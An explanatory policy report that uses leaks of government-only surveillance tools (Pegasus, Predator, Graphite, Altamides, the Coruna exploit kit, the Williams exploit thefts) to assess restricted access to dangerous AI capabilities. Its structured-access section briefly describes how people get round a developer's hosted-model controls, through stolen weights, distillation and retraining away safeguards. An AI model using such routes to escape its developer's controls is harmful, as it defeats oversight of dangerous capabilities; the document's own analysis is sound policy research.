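# What the leakage of restricted surveillance tools shows about restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities

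## What is restricted access, and what counts as a leak?

Restricted access means selling or lending a powerful tool only to users whom the seller or a government has approved. Surveillance technology has long been restricted this way. Commercial spyware, which private firms sell mainly to governments, secretly takes data from a phone or computer. A cell-site simulator, also called an IMSI catcher or Stingray, imitates a mobile phone mast so that its operator can identify, locate or intercept nearby phones. Given a photograph of a stranger, a face-search service returns matching images and links from a large collection. Firms sold all three on the promise that only governments or police would use them. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, claimed that its products "are used exclusively by government intelligence and law enforcement agencies" (quoted in Landi (2024), *Harmonizing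 Recent Campaigns to Tame the Hacking Marketplace*). Landi cites a count of at least 74 countries that have bought and used commercial spyware, so the group of approved users can still be large.

AI developers have begun to reserve their most dangerous capabilities for approved users, much as sellers of surveillance tools do, so it now matters to them whether capabilities restricted this way stay with those users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a program that offers advanced hacking abilities to vetted security professionals, while the company's general models block most such work.

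### Structured access

The theory behind these AI programmes comes largely from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter written when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading example. Under structured access, a developer lets people use an AI system through a service it controls instead of giving them a copy. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while still letting people use the safe ones.

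According to Shevlane, the developer has to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends the harm. The developer also has to prevent users from escaping those limits by altering the system or building their own version of it.

A developer can limit how a model is used through the software, as with a filter that blocks certain outputs, or through the procedure around it. To stop people using a language model for medical diagnosis, for example, the developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged, vet applicants and reject those who plan to diagnose patients. Neither measure works once the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are published, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer and retrain it until the safeguards are gone. Limits on use therefore depend on keeping the weights private.

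The preference for hosted services arises because a model is both a file that people can copy and share, and a tool they can use. A developer who shares the file gives people both, but one who keeps it on its own computers and lets people send requests gives them only the use of the tool. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Shevlane thinks a developer cannot share just enough of the file to allow good uses while preventing bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could then either get no text or find substitute code online and use the full chatbot. Developers also cannot take back information they have shared, and the people who receive it can give it to others.

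A hosted service lets the developer monitor how people use the system, limit the number of requests, change the rules and block users who break them. If users have a local copy, the developer can require a licence key, perhaps one that expires, or encrypt the weights, but cannot directly see what users are doing. Shevlane calls local control "an uphill struggle". The ability to withdraw access matters most when nobody can foresee the harm. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's shorter companion piece, links this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible. A developer that still holds the only copy can restrict or end access after harm appears.

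The chapter describes two of the ways people can get around hosting. Someone may break into the developer's servers and take the weights. Or a user may collect the system's answers and train a new model on them, which is now called distillation. Limiting the number of requests can slow this down.

The chapter also addresses the political objection that the scheme lets companies with a commercial interest decide who gets access to what. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that general release would not spread power evenly anyway. If everyone could get handcuffs, the police would still make the arrests. This reply is fair up to a point, but the approved users of surveillance tools are often the people with the most power to abuse them. Shevlane suggests that a developer could refuse governments that want AI for political repression, but a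 company allowed to sell only to governments would then have to turn away some of its only permitted customers.

Most later proposals set different levels of access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a range of policies for AI with hacking abilities, from promoting access for low-risk capabilities, through managed access, to denial by default for the riskiest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reserves the top tier for vetted organisations and purposes, with identity checks and logging. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) extends the term to the access that outside testers need. Shevlane's case rests on reasoning and a few examples with short track records, so it offers little evidence of how such limits hold up over a decade of sales. Surveillance vendors provide longer-term evidence, having sold their tools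 under four kinds of restriction for some time.

### Four ways to restrict a surveillance tool

One kind of restriction is a law that limits who may buy a tool. Section 2512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to knowingly make, possess, sell or advertise a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Government bodies, communications providers and their contractors are exempt in the normal course of their work. A law like this binds people who have no contract with the vendor, but only within the country's borders.

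An export licence restricts access at the point where a tool leaves the country. In December 2021 Israel's Defense Ministry published a stricter declaration for foreign states that want Israeli surveillance systems. The buyer must sign it as a condition of the licence (Kogosowski, 2021, *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy*). The ministry said Israel approves such exports "solely to governments", for investigating and preventing terrorism and crime (quoted in WorldECR, *States must sign new Israeli spyware end-user declaration*). A state that violates the declaration risks having the system limited or disconnected (Federman, 2021, *Fearing misuse, Israel tightens supervision of cyber exports*).

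Vendors also have their own sales policies. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023) describes Pegasus as a product for vetted intelligence and law enforcement agencies, under a licence that caps the number of installations in a given period. The company says it does not operate the product and cannot see in real time whom its customers investigate. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, concedes in the report that the company's processes "may not always prevent" misuse by government customers.

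The last kind is the hosted account, where the tool stays on the vendor's computers. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Adapted Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes how Bureau of Indian Affairs police use one such service, the face-search tool Clearview AI. Officers log in through a web page with individual credentials, upload a photograph and get back links to similar faces on the public internet. The bureau has no copy of the tool, and the rules allow searches only for official law enforcement purposes.

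These restrictions overlap (Pegasus is subject to both an export licence and a sales policy), and they differ in how well they meet Shevlane's two requirements. All four set rules on who may use the tool or for what purpose, but only the hosted account keeps the tool's working parts from the customer by default.

A vendor may also be able to withdraw access without being able to monitor use. NSO Group says it cannot watch its customers in real time, yet Federman reports that company officials have acknowledged cutting off several of them for misuse. Such a vendor can act once someone else finds the abuse. A vendor that hosts its tool could in principle see every search, but someone still has to review the searches. Clearview AI's *Code of Conduct* gives that job to the customer, which must appoint an administrator with access to its users' search histories. The Interior Department's assessment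 says user activity is "subject to oversight" but also that the department receives no administrative reporting from the platform, which leaves it unclear who would notice an officer looking up a neighbour.

### Leakage and its five routes

Leakage is the use of a restricted capability by someone the restriction was meant to exclude, or for a purpose it was meant to prevent. The second part covers cases such as a police force that uses lawfully bought spyware to track a journalist. Nothing has leaked in the everyday sense, since the software stayed with the police, but they have broken the promise on which the vendor sold it.

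Arms control has a precedent for counting both. The United Nations' *Diversion typology* (2020), a paper on ammunition, notes that diversion has no universally agreed definition and adopts one that covers movement "to an unauthorized end user or for unlawful end use". It sorts cases by where control failed: forged documents, capture in battle, poorly guarded stores, and state-backed retransfers. For surveillance tools, it helps to reserve "diversion" for sales and transfers to the wrong buyer and to name the other routes separately.

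To tell the routes apart, suppose a company makes a handset that opens any electronic door lock and sells it only to fire brigades, for reaching people trapped in burning buildings. The company also runs a website where a firefighter can log in, type a lock's serial number and receive the opening code.

| Route | What happens | With the lock opener |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Someone sells or transfers the tool to a buyer outside the permitted class | A dealer sells a handset to a debt collector |
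| Misuse by an approved user | A permitted holder uses the tool for a forbidden purpose | A firefighter lets himself into a former partner's flat |
| Theft of the tool | An outsider or insider takes a working copy of the software, code or device | A burglar takes a handset from a fire engine, or an engineer leaves the company with its software |
| Shared or stolen access | An outsider uses an approved user's account, login or device without holding a copy of the tool | A firefighter gives a cousin the website password |
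| Independent replication | An outsider builds an equivalent capability without taking the original | A locksmith studies the locks and builds an opener |

In real cases, these routes overlap. If the engineer sells the stolen software to a gang, which sells it on to a dozen others, the route is still theft, because theft first took the tool out of the approved circle. If a debt collector uses forged fire-brigade papers to buy a handset, the route is diversion, because the company made the sale. Favours are harder to classify. If the cousin logs in, that is shared access. If the firefighter looks up the code and reads it to the cousin over the phone, that is misuse by an approved user, even though the cousin can open the same door in both cases.

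Unlike the other kinds of leak, replication doesn't require getting hold of the original. The United Nations paper doesn't count illicit manufacture as diversion, because it helps unauthorised users get ammunition without any being taken from legal stocks. That definition would be too narrow for software, since a home-made equivalent ends the approved users' monopoly just as a stolen original does. Shevlane's second requirement covers reproduction for that reason.

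Distillation falls between misuse and replication. A customer of the lock website who collects thousands of codes and works out the rule behind them starts by misusing the website and ends up with a tool that works without it. Sometimes replication takes only time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that the leading Chinese models are four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. A gap like that puts a rough limit on how long a restriction can keep a given level of ability scarce, though it doesn't show how the followers catch up.

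### Measuring a leak

Four measures make the cases comparable. The first is the time from a tool's release to its first known leak. An earlier leak may have gone undiscovered, so the true interval could be shorter but not longer. Where the record gives both the date of the leak and the date of its discovery, the interval ends on the date of the leak.

Next is the number and kind of outsiders who got the tool. The kind has to accompany the number because a debt collector and a foreign intelligence service each count as one. When approved users misuse the tool, no outsider gets it, so the nearest equivalent is the number of permitted holders who broke the rules.

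Harm is a separate question, and usually the worst documented of the four. An outsider may hold a tool for years and do little with it, or one leak may do enormous damage. Landi cites an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to gain access) that the United States built and that North Korea and Russia reused in the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

The last measure is whether anyone could take the access back, which depends largely on the route. The lock company can change the cousin's password in a minute, and it can close the account of a brigade that tolerates break-ins. It cannot recall the engineer's copy of the software, let alone the locksmith's invention. Exploits are a partial exception, because a copy stops working against any machine whose owner has patched the flaw. The equivalent for the lock company is replacing the locks.

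### Why a leak is not yet a failure

Suppose twenty handsets go missing in five years. Whether the restriction failed depends on what would have happened without it. If the company had sold to anyone who could pay, burglars all over the country might have owned handsets within a year, and losing only twenty would look like a success. If the handset was so expensive and awkward that few burglars would have bothered with it, the restriction achieved little and may have kept useful equipment from ambulance crews. The right comparison is with unrestricted sale, on the same four measures, with some allowance for the beneficial uses that the restriction prevents.

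Some firms sell phone-spying apps openly to consumers, so that market gives a rough idea of the other side of that comparison. Have I Been Pwned's *Spyic Data Breach* reports that a breach at one such service in February 2025 exposed almost 876,000 customer email addresses. A year later a hacker took 536,000 customer records from a company allegedly behind several phone-tracking services, according to TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists*.

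Compared with 74 countries, those numbers suggest that restriction keeps the number of buyers small. They don't show much more than that, because an email address doesn't confirm that its owner spied on anyone, and one government can watch many phones. The consumer apps are also different products from Pegasus, so nobody knows how many private customers Pegasus would have found if it had been sold openly.

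Counting leaks can also understate their effect. A thousand firefighters who each misuse a handset once open a thousand doors, while one engineer who publishes the software opens every door but adds only one leak to the count.

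## Did spyware sold only to governments stay within its permitted uses?

The best-known commercial spyware seems to have stayed mostly with governments, but they have repeatedly used it on journalists, activists and political opponents. There is also some evidence that private clients have obtained surveillance tools through resellers. That evidence is thinner, but it has been harder to dismiss since 2025.

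### How a government-only sale works

A vendor or its reseller first offers the system to a police force or intelligence agency. An Israeli vendor then needs an export licence from Israel's Defense Ministry, which requires the buying state to sign the declaration on permitted uses. The vendor installs the system and usually stays involved afterwards, because phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware depends on. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) lists technical upgrades, product updates and training among the services that vendors provide after a sale.

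The customer chooses the targets. Its operators may send a message with a link and wait for the victim to open it. The most expensive products offer "zero-click" infection, which takes over a phone without its owner doing anything.

Vendors say they know little about how customers use their products. First Wap, a phone-tracking company based in Jakarta, says it has no further knowledge of this "after installation", and NSO Group makes much the same claim. Feldstein and Kot describe a closer relationship, in which firms like NSO Group offer support ranging from monitoring targets to routine servicing. Even if the vendors are right, a supplier has some power over a customer that needs regular updates from it.

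The weakest part of the arrangement is the buyer's promise to keep to the permitted uses. The state that signs it also controls the agencies that use the spyware, and its own prosecutors would have to investigate any breach.

### How many governments have bought these tools

The figure of at least 74 buyer governments comes from an inventory that Feldstein and Kot compiled for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. It covers publicly reported purchases and uses from 2011 to 2023. It includes digital forensics tools, which extract data from phones that police have seized, as well as spyware that works at a distance, so the number of governments that bought spyware could be lower. The number could also be higher, because the inventory includes only deals that somebody uncovered. NSO Group, Germany's FinFisher and Italy's Hacking Team appear in it most often, and Feldstein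 and Kot suspect that journalists' close attention to these three vendors may have left other sellers' deals unnoticed.

An earlier version of the inventory, from December 2020, listed 65 governments. The increase of nine in a little over two years may include old customers whom nobody had noticed, because the authors reorganised the data and drew on a wave of new reporting.

The mix of buyers matters more for leakage than the exact total. Feldstein and Kot class 44 of the 74 governments as autocracies and 30 as democracies. Restricting sales to governments does little to exclude those that treat opposition as a crime. Fifty-six of the 74 bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it, so Israel's licensing decisions bear on about three-quarters of the known buyers.

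### Pegasus

NSO Group's customers are supposed to use Pegasus against terrorism and serious crime. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, a consortium of sixteen media outlets, published evidence of very different uses. Two of its partners, Amnesty International and the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories, had obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had reportedly selected for targeting. Feldstein and Kot report that the consortium identified more than 1,000 people in over fifty countries, including 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists, at least 65 business executives and more than 600 politicians and officials. Ten prime ministers, three presidents and a king were also on the list.

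A number on the list suggests that a client was interested in someone, but only an examination of the phone can show whether the client then hacked it. The list also can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse, because reporters identified only about 2% of the people on it, and a prime minister's number is easier to trace than a drug dealer's. It does give some idea of the minimum scale of misuse. Unless NSO's clients had good grounds to suspect most of the journalists and activists of serious crimes, they selected well over a hundred people whom the terms of sale should have protected.

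In some cases investigators have also found physical evidence. After the exiled Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi was killed in his country's consulate in Türkiye, they found Pegasus on the phones of close associates. Feldstein and Kot think Saudi operatives probably used information from those phones to help plan the murder.

The United States blacklisted NSO Group in 2021, and the company has since conceded that its vetting may not always prevent misuse.

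In Mexico, resellers made spyware purchases hard to trace. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study of middlemen by the Atlantic Council, another US think tank, reports that ten resellers helped sell Pegasus to government buyers. The Mexican resellers wrote vague and misleading contracts that concealed both the product and its maker. An auditor who reads such a contract may not realise that the agency has bought spyware, and so has no reason to ask whom it is watching.

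### Predator in Greece

Intellexa, a group of surveillance companies founded by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, sells spyware called Predator. According to in.gr's *Tal Dilian to Mega* (2026), Dilian says the company provides it "legally and exclusively" to authorised governments and law enforcement. Its permitted purpose is therefore much the same as that of Pegasus, but its targets in Greece included much of the political and military elite.

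The scandal began in March 2022, when the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis discovered that Predator had infected his phone. He also learned that Greece's National Intelligence Service (EYP) had wiretapped him by conventional means, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026). Four months later Nikos Androulakis, leader of the opposition party PASOK, found that someone had tried to infect his phone while he was a member of the European Parliament. The head of EYP resigned that August, as did the prime minister's nephew, who oversaw the service as a senior official in the prime minister's office. The news agency AFP reports more than 90 targets between 2020 and 2022, including politicians, journalists, business leaders and senior officers.

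Who ran the Predator spyware is still in dispute. The Greek government has argued that private actors did it on their own, according to To Vima's *Intellexa founder Dilian challenges government spyware narrative*. In July 2024 the Supreme Court prosecutor shelved the case against EYP, Greece's intelligence service, having found no evidence that it used the malware (Reuters, *Greek prosecutor drops case against spy service over malware use*, 2024). A European Parliament inquiry had concluded that the country's top political leadership used it. Greek journalists found at least 27 people whom EYP had placed under surveillance and who had also been targeted with Predator. The prosecutor's investigators interviewed none of them, according to OCCRP's *Greek Supreme Court chief prosecutor exonerates intel service of spyware attack*.

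On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people: Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou, the former Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios, and Yiannis Lavranos, who owned the company through which Predator was bought. The case covered 87 phones. The Press Project's *Predator wiretapping trial* lists five completed offences, including the infection of Koukakis's phone, and 82 attempts. The attack relied on text messages with a bait link, which most recipients evidently didn't open. A failed attempt still counts as misuse, although it does less harm.

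The court imposed nominal sentences of 126 years, with eight to be served, and suspended them pending appeal. It also asked prosecutors to investigate possible espionage by the four defendants and others, and the role of the person who owned the prepaid card used to pay for the infected messages. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) welcomes the verdict as the first by a Greek court to hold spyware executives accountable for how customers used their technology, but objects that nobody has prosecuted the people who ordered the surveillance.

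In July, after the verdict, it emerged that Dilian had stated in writing that the company sold Predator to Greek state authorities. He made the statement in an Israeli defamation suit against Koukakis, filed the previous November. Politis' *New Filing in Israel Reignites Greek Wiretapping Case* says Dilian called the sale entirely legal and denied any part in illegal surveillance. A government spokesman dismissed the filing as a lawyer's assertions. Eight victims are suing Intellexa and people linked to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

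None of this has persuaded prosecutors to reopen the file on state involvement. One Supreme Court prosecutor refused in April 2026, ruling that the evidence from the trial did not amount to new facts, as To Vima reported. That prosecutor's successor rejected four more requests in August, including one from a former prime minister, Antonis Samaras, who wanted an explanation of the apparent attempt on his phone. ot.gr's *Wiretapping Scandal Filed Away for a Third Time* (2026) reports the prosecutor's reasoning that Dilian and the other three could not be witnesses because they were themselves involved in the case. This excludes testimony from the only defendant who has said publicly who the customer was. In November a complaint from a serving EYP official, who said that Predator had infected the official's phone, was also archived, according to Παπαδομανωλάκης (2026), in *Υποκλοπές*. The four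 defendants' appeal hearing is due on 11 December 2026, according to To Vima's *Greece wiretapping case appeal set for December 2026*.

If Dilian is telling the truth about the customer, Greece is a case of misuse by an approved user. If the government is right, private operators obtained a tool that its maker says it sells only to states, which would be diversion. Each has an obvious interest in blaming the other. Misuse by the state, perhaps with private contractors doing the work, is more likely, because 27 people were under both kinds of surveillance. A private operator with no link to EYP would have had to pick those people by coincidence. No Greek court has ruled on the question.

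### Graphite in Italy

Paragon Solutions, the Israeli company that makes the spyware Graphite, says it sells only to governments and has presented itself as an ethical supplier. In 2025 WhatsApp warned some users about a suspected spyware attack that exploited a flaw in the app. Reporters identified at least seven of them in Italy, according to the investigative outlet IrpiMedia. They included Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia of Mediterranea, a group that rescues migrants at sea, and Francesco Cancellato, the editor-in-chief of the news site Fanpage. Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone, one of Italy's richest businessmen, received the same warning. In *Graphite Caught*, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later reported finding traces of Graphite on the activists' phones and identified a second target at Fanpage.

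Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies suspended their use of Graphite on 14 February 2025. In June Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees them, reported on its inquiry and confirmed that they had spied on Casarini and Caccia, apparently within the law, under three successive prime ministers. It also concluded that they had not spied on the editor, Cancellato. According to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*, the committee suggested that there was no proof that Graphite had infected his phone. It did not look into the case of Ciro Pellegrino, the other Fanpage journalist.

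In March 2026, Italian prosecutors confirmed that Cancellato's phone had been hacked. Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) asks why no earlier official investigation had confirmed this. Nobody has publicly established who did it. An Italian agency might have hacked the phone without the committee finding out, or the operator might have worked for another of Paragon's government customers. Someone outside the permitted class might also have had the tool, though there is no direct evidence of this. Italian magistrates formally requested information from the Israeli authorities but more than a year later had received nothing, according to Wanted in Rome's *Paragon's Spyware Infected Phones in Italy* (2026).

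The facts of the activists' case are largely agreed, but whether the surveillance was misuse is disputed. If it was lawful, as the committee thought, Italy could say that it had kept its promise as a buyer. Critics who think a state should never use spyware against people who rescue migrants would still count it as misuse. A vendor that forbids only unlawful surveillance leaves that question to each customer's legal system, so identical contracts can allow very different uses in countries with different laws.

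The vendor and the customer also give different accounts of how the relationship ended. Press reports said that Paragon cut Italy off after the first cases became public. Copasir's report, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening*, says the agencies had decided to terminate the contract anyway. The spyware had been in use for years before WhatsApp's warnings made the matter public.

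### Resellers and the wrong buyers

In all three cases the restriction was supposed to work at the moment of sale, but middlemen make that harder. Roberts and colleagues distinguish two kinds of middlemen. A broker buys a component, usually an exploit or knowledge of a flaw, and sells it to a vendor, a government or another broker. A reseller obtains the rights to a finished product, often repackages it with training and technical support, and sells the bundle to new customers. The study draws on leaked documents, press reports, and anonymous interviews and roundtables held with people in the trade in late 2025. These sources can explain how middlemen operate but not what share of sales goes through them.

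Each additional reseller or broker in a spyware sale makes it harder for a licensing official to see who the final customer is. In 2017 the vendor QuaDream set up a reseller, InReach, to promote its Reign spyware outside Israel and get around European export rules. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 an Intellexa reseller sold Intellexa's product to a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands, which supplied it to the Bangladeshi state.

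Vendors can get a similar benefit by opening offices of their own. Feldstein and Kot found that NSO Group had set up subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus to help sell its products, and that Intellexa had set up in Cyprus, Greece and Malta. They argue that firms choose European Union countries that enforce export controls weakly.

The final user in most of these deals was a government, so they are poor evidence that resellers routinely pass spyware to criminals or companies. The middlemen mainly helped governments buy tools that some country's rules would have denied them, and in Bangladesh's case those rules were its own. Whether such a sale counts as diversion depends on how narrowly the original licence defined the buyer. If the licence allowed a sale only to one ministry in one country, a sale to any other government would be diversion.

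### First Wap's private clients

Stronger evidence of private use comes from phone tracking, a related business with the same sales pitch. First Wap sells Altamides, a system that finds phones by abusing SS7, an old signalling protocol that telephone networks use to communicate with one another. The user enters a phone number and gets the phone's location without installing anything on it. The company later added ways to intercept calls and text messages and to break into WhatsApp accounts.

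A reporter found an archive of Altamides tracking operations on the deep web, and more than 70 journalists from 14 outlets then worked on it. Lighthouse Reports' *Surveillance Secrets* describes 1.5 million records covering more than 14,000 phone numbers, with people tracked in over 160 countries. The reporters spent months matching numbers to owners and grouping them by time and place. Some targets resembled the political cases above. Altamides users had tracked associates of the Rwandan opposition figure Patrick Karegeya before his assassination in South Africa, and the Italian journalist Gianluigi Nuzzi just after he published an exposé of Vatican corruption.

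Other targets in the archive include hundreds of ordinary people who had nothing to do with the state, among them a teacher, a therapist and a tattoo artist. One woman, whom the reporters call Sophia, was on holiday in Goa in 2012 when a man who had been pursuing her used the system to follow her movements. He tracked her over ten months.

Private clients seem to have gained access to the tool through middlemen. Confidential documents describe how KCS Group, a British corporate investigations firm, tried to sell Altamides to governments in North Africa during the Arab Spring while using it to gather information on its clients' opponents. In this report's terms, that is diversion to a company, followed by use on behalf of clients who never held a copy. KCS Group told the reporters that it had not sold or used "inappropriate surveillance materials".

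To find out whether such sales had stopped, Lighthouse Reports sent two undercover reporters to a surveillance trade fair in Prague in June 2025. They posed as consultants with several possible clients, including the sanctioned owner of a private mining company who wanted to disrupt environmental protests. First Wap's sales director, Günther Rudolph, said that a European could go to prison for arranging the deal, then explained that the company would run such a sale through Jakarta. The next day, the discussion turned to using a new shell company to hide the connection. Amnesty International's *Europe* (2025) points out that Indonesia places fewer restrictions on exports of surveillance technology.

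First Wap denies any illegal activity. It says it vets every government client or final user for sanctions before signing, and that its executives in Prague were discussing only what was technically feasible. No sale took place, so the test showed what the company's salespeople were willing to discuss, not what the company would have delivered. The archive and the KCS documents are better evidence that private clients used the system, though they cover an earlier period.

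Altamides is also a different and weaker product than Pegasus, so its sales to private clients don't show that such clients have had the same success in buying zero-click spyware. Both companies promise that only governments use their tools, but First Wap's promise was false.

### Is misuse rare, and do vendors cut off offenders?

Surveillance companies usually answer these cases by saying that misuse is rare. To support that, a company would need to know how many people its customers have targeted and how many of those targets were legitimate. A company that says it can't see how customers use its product has no good basis for saying that they rarely misuse it.

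Critics can't calculate a reliable rate either, because investigators look where they expect to find abuse and police forces don't publish lists of legitimate targets, such as drug traffickers. Quite possibly, most operations, even with Pegasus, are ordinary criminal investigations. But "abuse is rare" can mean either that few operations are abusive or that few customers commit abuse, and the second claim looks much harder to defend. Feldstein and Kot conclude that both autocracies and democracies routinely conduct unlawful surveillance of rivals, journalists and critics. Intellexa's customers alone have included Egypt's intelligence services and the government of Vietnam, which tried to hack the devices of US officials, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026).

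Vendors sometimes cut off clients who abuse their spyware. NSO Group has disconnected customers, and Paragon may have done so in Italy. But the public learned of the abuses in these cases from a leaked list, a journalist's infected phone and a warning from WhatsApp. If a vendor acts only after an outsider exposes abuse, the threat of losing access mainly deters customers who expect to be caught.

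A customer that loses one supplier can also find another. According to Feldstein and Kot, governments that had bought from FinFisher and Hacking Team moved on to NSO Group, Candiru and Cytrox (the Intellexa company that developed Predator). Egyptian operators didn't need to switch. Citizen Lab found Pegasus and Predator on the phone of the opposition politician Ayman Nour at the same time. Uren (2025) argues in *Small Beer Surveillance Firms Escape Crackdown, for Now* that pressure on the famous spyware companies has hurt them badly, while smaller firms such as First Wap carry on.

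Misuse by approved users therefore accounts for most of the documented harm from spyware sold only to governments. These customers qualified to buy the tool because they were governments, so they generally didn't need to steal it or deceive the vendor about who they were. Some could then choose targets with little supervision.

Surveillance tools may reach private clients more often than the record suggests. Politicians and journalists sometimes have experts examine their phones, and their cases make news when the experts find spyware. A person whose stalker has bought access to a tracking system is much less likely to find out, especially when the system leaves no trace on the phone. Sophia's case became known only because a reporter came across First Wap's archive.

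## How did government hacking tools reach spies and criminals?

Complete spyware systems such as Pegasus are rarely found outside governments, but the exploits that break into phones have spread much more widely. In 2025, a spyware vendor's customer, a suspected Russian espionage group and a gang of cryptocurrency thieves all used the same set of iPhone exploits. Over the previous three years, an executive at a company that builds hacking tools for the United States secretly sold its tools to a broker in Russia.

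### Why exploits spread and lose their value

An attack on a phone usually has two stages. Exploits get past the phone's defences, and then a separate program, the payload, collects messages, photographs or passwords. Modern phones have several layers of defence, so attackers join exploits into a chain in which each one opens the way for the next. The chain is the expensive part to build, and it can deliver almost any payload. A gang that gets hold of a government's exploits can attach its own program for emptying cryptocurrency wallets, which takes far less skill to write than the exploits.

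An employee can copy an exploit without removing the original, so the owner may not notice for years. Exploits are also harder to protect than most secret software because attackers have to send them to their victims. Vendors disguise the code and send it to few people, but anyone who catches an attack in progress may be able to recover a working copy.

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, so it works even on a phone with every update installed. The release of a fix matters a great deal to an intelligence service that wants one particular minister's phone, but much less to a thief, who can rob anyone who hasn't installed it.

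The fix also gives attackers less reason to use the exploit sparingly. Each use of a zero-day exploit risks exposing the flaw, but once the flaw is public and fixed, attackers have little secrecy left to protect and little reason not to try the exploit on everyone.

### Coruna

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes the best-documented example, an iPhone exploit kit also called Coruna. The kit contains 23 exploits arranged in five complete chains. Together they target iPhone software versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google's researchers saw three different users of the kit during 2025.

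| When Google saw it | Who was using it | Whom they attacked | Time since Apple fixed the newest browser flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a surveillance vendor that Google does not name | A small number of chosen targets | 13 months |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites | About a year and a half |
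| End of 2025 | A criminal group operating from China | Anyone who opened one of many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, on a vulnerable iPhone | Nearly two years |

Google captured part of one exploit chain in February and a few more pieces in the summer, before the Russian group's server went offline. It got the complete kit from the criminals, who at least once put a developer's test version online with the exploits and their internal names undisguised. Google obtained the kit without breaking into anyone's systems, and another group could have done the same.

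The criminals seem to have added their own payload to someone else's exploits. The exploits come with extensive documentation in what Google judges to be native English, while the payload's messages are in Chinese. Google thinks a language model may have written some of the payload's comments. The payload looks for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account", which Google would not expect of a surveillance vendor's product.

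Apple fixed the newest of the browser flaws on 22 January 2024. The attack begins in the browser, so the criminals could mainly reach phones that had not been updated for almost two years. Even the surveillance vendor's customer, when Google noticed it, was using an exploit for a flaw fixed more than a year earlier. Google does not estimate how many people lost money.

The groups may not have obtained the kit in the order they were seen using it. The Russian group could have had it for months before anyone noticed. It is also unclear where the leak began. If the unnamed vendor was the original supplier, its customer may have been an approved user, and the Russian group was probably the first unapproved one. If the vendor had bought the exploits second-hand, they had already leaked by February. Google calls the kit's path "unclear" and says only that it suggests an active market for used zero-day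 exploits.

Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, examined Coruna's code and concluded that the kit is an updated version of the framework behind at least part of Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the company discovered in 2023. The targets included dozens of Kaspersky's own employees. One of Coruna's exploits is a revised version of a Triangulation exploit. The code also supports Apple processors released only in late 2023, so the original developers kept working on the kit after Triangulation became public. Kaspersky does not name them or explain how others obtained the kit.

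### The Williams thefts

The route is much clearer in the case of Peter Williams, the Australian former general manager of Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits and other hacking tools exclusively for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components between about 2022 and 2025. He sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises to customers including the Russian government.

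The contracts accounted for the risk that an exploit would stop working. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, a cybersecurity journalist's account based on court records, reports that Williams made his first deal in April 2022, for about $240,000. The broker agreed to pay more after confirming that the exploit worked, and more again if Williams kept it up to date. In December 2023 he signed a $2 million contract for a single tool. Another deal included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, and the records show he received at least $1.3 million.

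Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. Zero Day reports that the basis for the figure is unclear, though Williams had told the FBI that two of the tools alone accounted for a loss of about that size. The figure covers only the company's loss and excludes harm to people whose devices were hacked. Prosecutors said the exploits "were likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims" but did not identify any.

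On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The court also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

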